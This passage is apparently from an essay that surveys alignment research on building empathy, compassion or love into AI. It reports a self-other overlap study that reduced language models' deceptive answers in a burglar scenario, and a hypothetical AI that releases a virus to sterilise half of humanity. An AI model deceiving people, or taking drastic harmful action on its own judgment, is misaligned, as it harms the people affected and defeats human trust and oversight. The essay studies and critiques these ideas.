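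The same pattern can also respond to emotions that aren't the model's own, such as when the model writes about a frightened character or reads a frightened message. A novelist can likewise use her understanding of fear to write about a soldier without being afraid herself. Such a pattern might be part of cognitive empathy, and if it makes the model treat someone's danger as urgent, it would serve much of the purpose DeBaets gave to emotion. Véliz would reply that a machine with such patterns still doesn't know what fear is like.

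### Training a model to treat others like itself

Another line of research tries to train a mechanism like empathy into models. *Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions it as one possible route to safer AI. Researchers call it self-other overlap, and Marc Carauleanu and his colleagues at the company AE Studio tested it on language models in 2024. It works roughly like this:

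1. Write pairs of prompts that are the same except that one is about the model and the other is about someone else.
2. Record the model's internal activity for both.
3. Train the model to make the two patterns of activity more alike, without ruining its ability to do other tasks.

The researchers hoped that a model would be less likely to deceive others if it represented them much as it represented itself. Brain scans of kidney donors showed a similar overlap between their brain activity when they dreaded pain and when they watched a stranger dread it.

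In the main test, a burglar called Bob asks the model which of two rooms to go to, and the model can send him to the one with a cheap object or the one with an expensive object. After the training, deceptive answers fell from about 74% to 17% in a small model and from 100% to 9% in a larger one, with little loss of general ability.

The effect is large, but the story is an odd test of moral improvement because many people would think it right to mislead a burglar. The training made the models more honest in this situation, but the result doesn't show that they became better judges of when honesty matters. The researchers also tried variations on the story, but a few stories can't show that the effect would extend to a hospital.

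Self-other overlap also differs from concern. A nurse who couldn't tell her patient's fear from her own would panic along with him. Treating others as you treat yourself helps them only if you look after yourself. The machine on the ward has no interests, so even a perfect overlap between itself and the dying man might give it no reason to ease his breathing.

### Building compassion or love into machines

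People who want to build compassionate machines mean very different things by compassion. *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio, 2021) starts from the claim that all machines are psychopaths by default. In its example, an AI learns that humanity will probably die out if its population keeps growing, so it releases a virus that sterilises half of all people. Most people are horrified by this, and Gonier and colleagues think the reason is that people imagine it happening to themselves and those they love, not that they consult a theory.

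However, a machine could reject the plan without feeling horror, by giving weight to people's right to decide whether to have children. Gonier and colleagues think the crucial ability is to understand accurately how actions affect other people's emotional states, and they suggest measuring success by comparing machines' performance with people's. By this definition, a machine could have enough empathy without feeling anything.

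In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) defines machine love as unconditional support that enables people to pursue their own growth, and he explicitly leaves out feeling. He borrows from the psychologist Erich Fromm, who saw love as a skill that combines care, readiness to respond, respect for the other person's autonomy, and knowledge of them.

Lehman illustrates the need for such love with a simulated person who wanders round a grid trying to meet a series of needs, from shelter up to creative work. In one version, the most attractive squares are also the most satisfying. In another, Lehman adds squares that look like excellent sources of company but meet that need slowly, as an addictive app might. A system that judged success by how long the person stayed on a square would count a long stay there as success, even though the person got no further. A loving system would pay attention to whether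 the person's needs were met.

The love Lehman describes is unconditional, like agape, but it is closer to Kant's practical love than to felt concern. It also includes the respect that was missing when Mark tried to change gay people for their own good. Whether to call it love is partly a matter of definition. A lonely user might be much better off with such a system than with one that kept him scrolling, but still want someone to love him in the ordinary sense.

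Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, come closer to the universal side of agape. They propose building AI around four Buddhist ideas, including "boundless care", an unconditional, impartial care for the flourishing of all beings. They report that prompting GPT-4o to reflect on these ideas improved its results on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests.

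The prompts made the model's answers safer, but this doesn't show that the model cared about any beings, let alone all of them. A secular reminder to think about who might get hurt could conceivably have worked as well. The paper's larger proposal is to build care into how a system understands the world, which a prompt doesn't do.

In 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, arguing that a mother and her baby are our best example of a less intelligent being influencing a more intelligent one. A mother's love is unconditional but not impartial, since she loves her own child far more than other people's. A machine's maternal love would be closer to agape only if the machine regarded everyone as its child, and adults might not want to be treated as children.

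In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, including people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that companies have concentrated on preventing AI from doing harm and should also design it to support human flourishing. Their goal is also to benefit people rather than to create machines that feel. To avoid paternalism, they want people and communities to decide for themselves what flourishing means, so that a machine helps someone pursue her own deeper aims instead of imposing its maker's.

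*Sentience-Based Alignment Strategies* is unusual in considering whether to give AI genuine compassion. It suggests that a superintelligent machine might be safer if it felt compassion, because simulated compassion might not reliably produce moral behaviour. But a machine that could feel might develop unpredictable aims of its own, or be distressed at having to serve. We might also be unable to tell whether its compassion was real.

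The post discusses a compromise that would ban artificial suffering but allow machines to have pleasant or neutral experiences. The drawback, according to the post, is that this might remove part of what makes people compassionate, because someone who has never suffered may not grasp what is at stake for those who do. If Véliz is right about pain, a machine that could feel pleasure but not suffer still wouldn't fully understand why the dying man needs his morphine.
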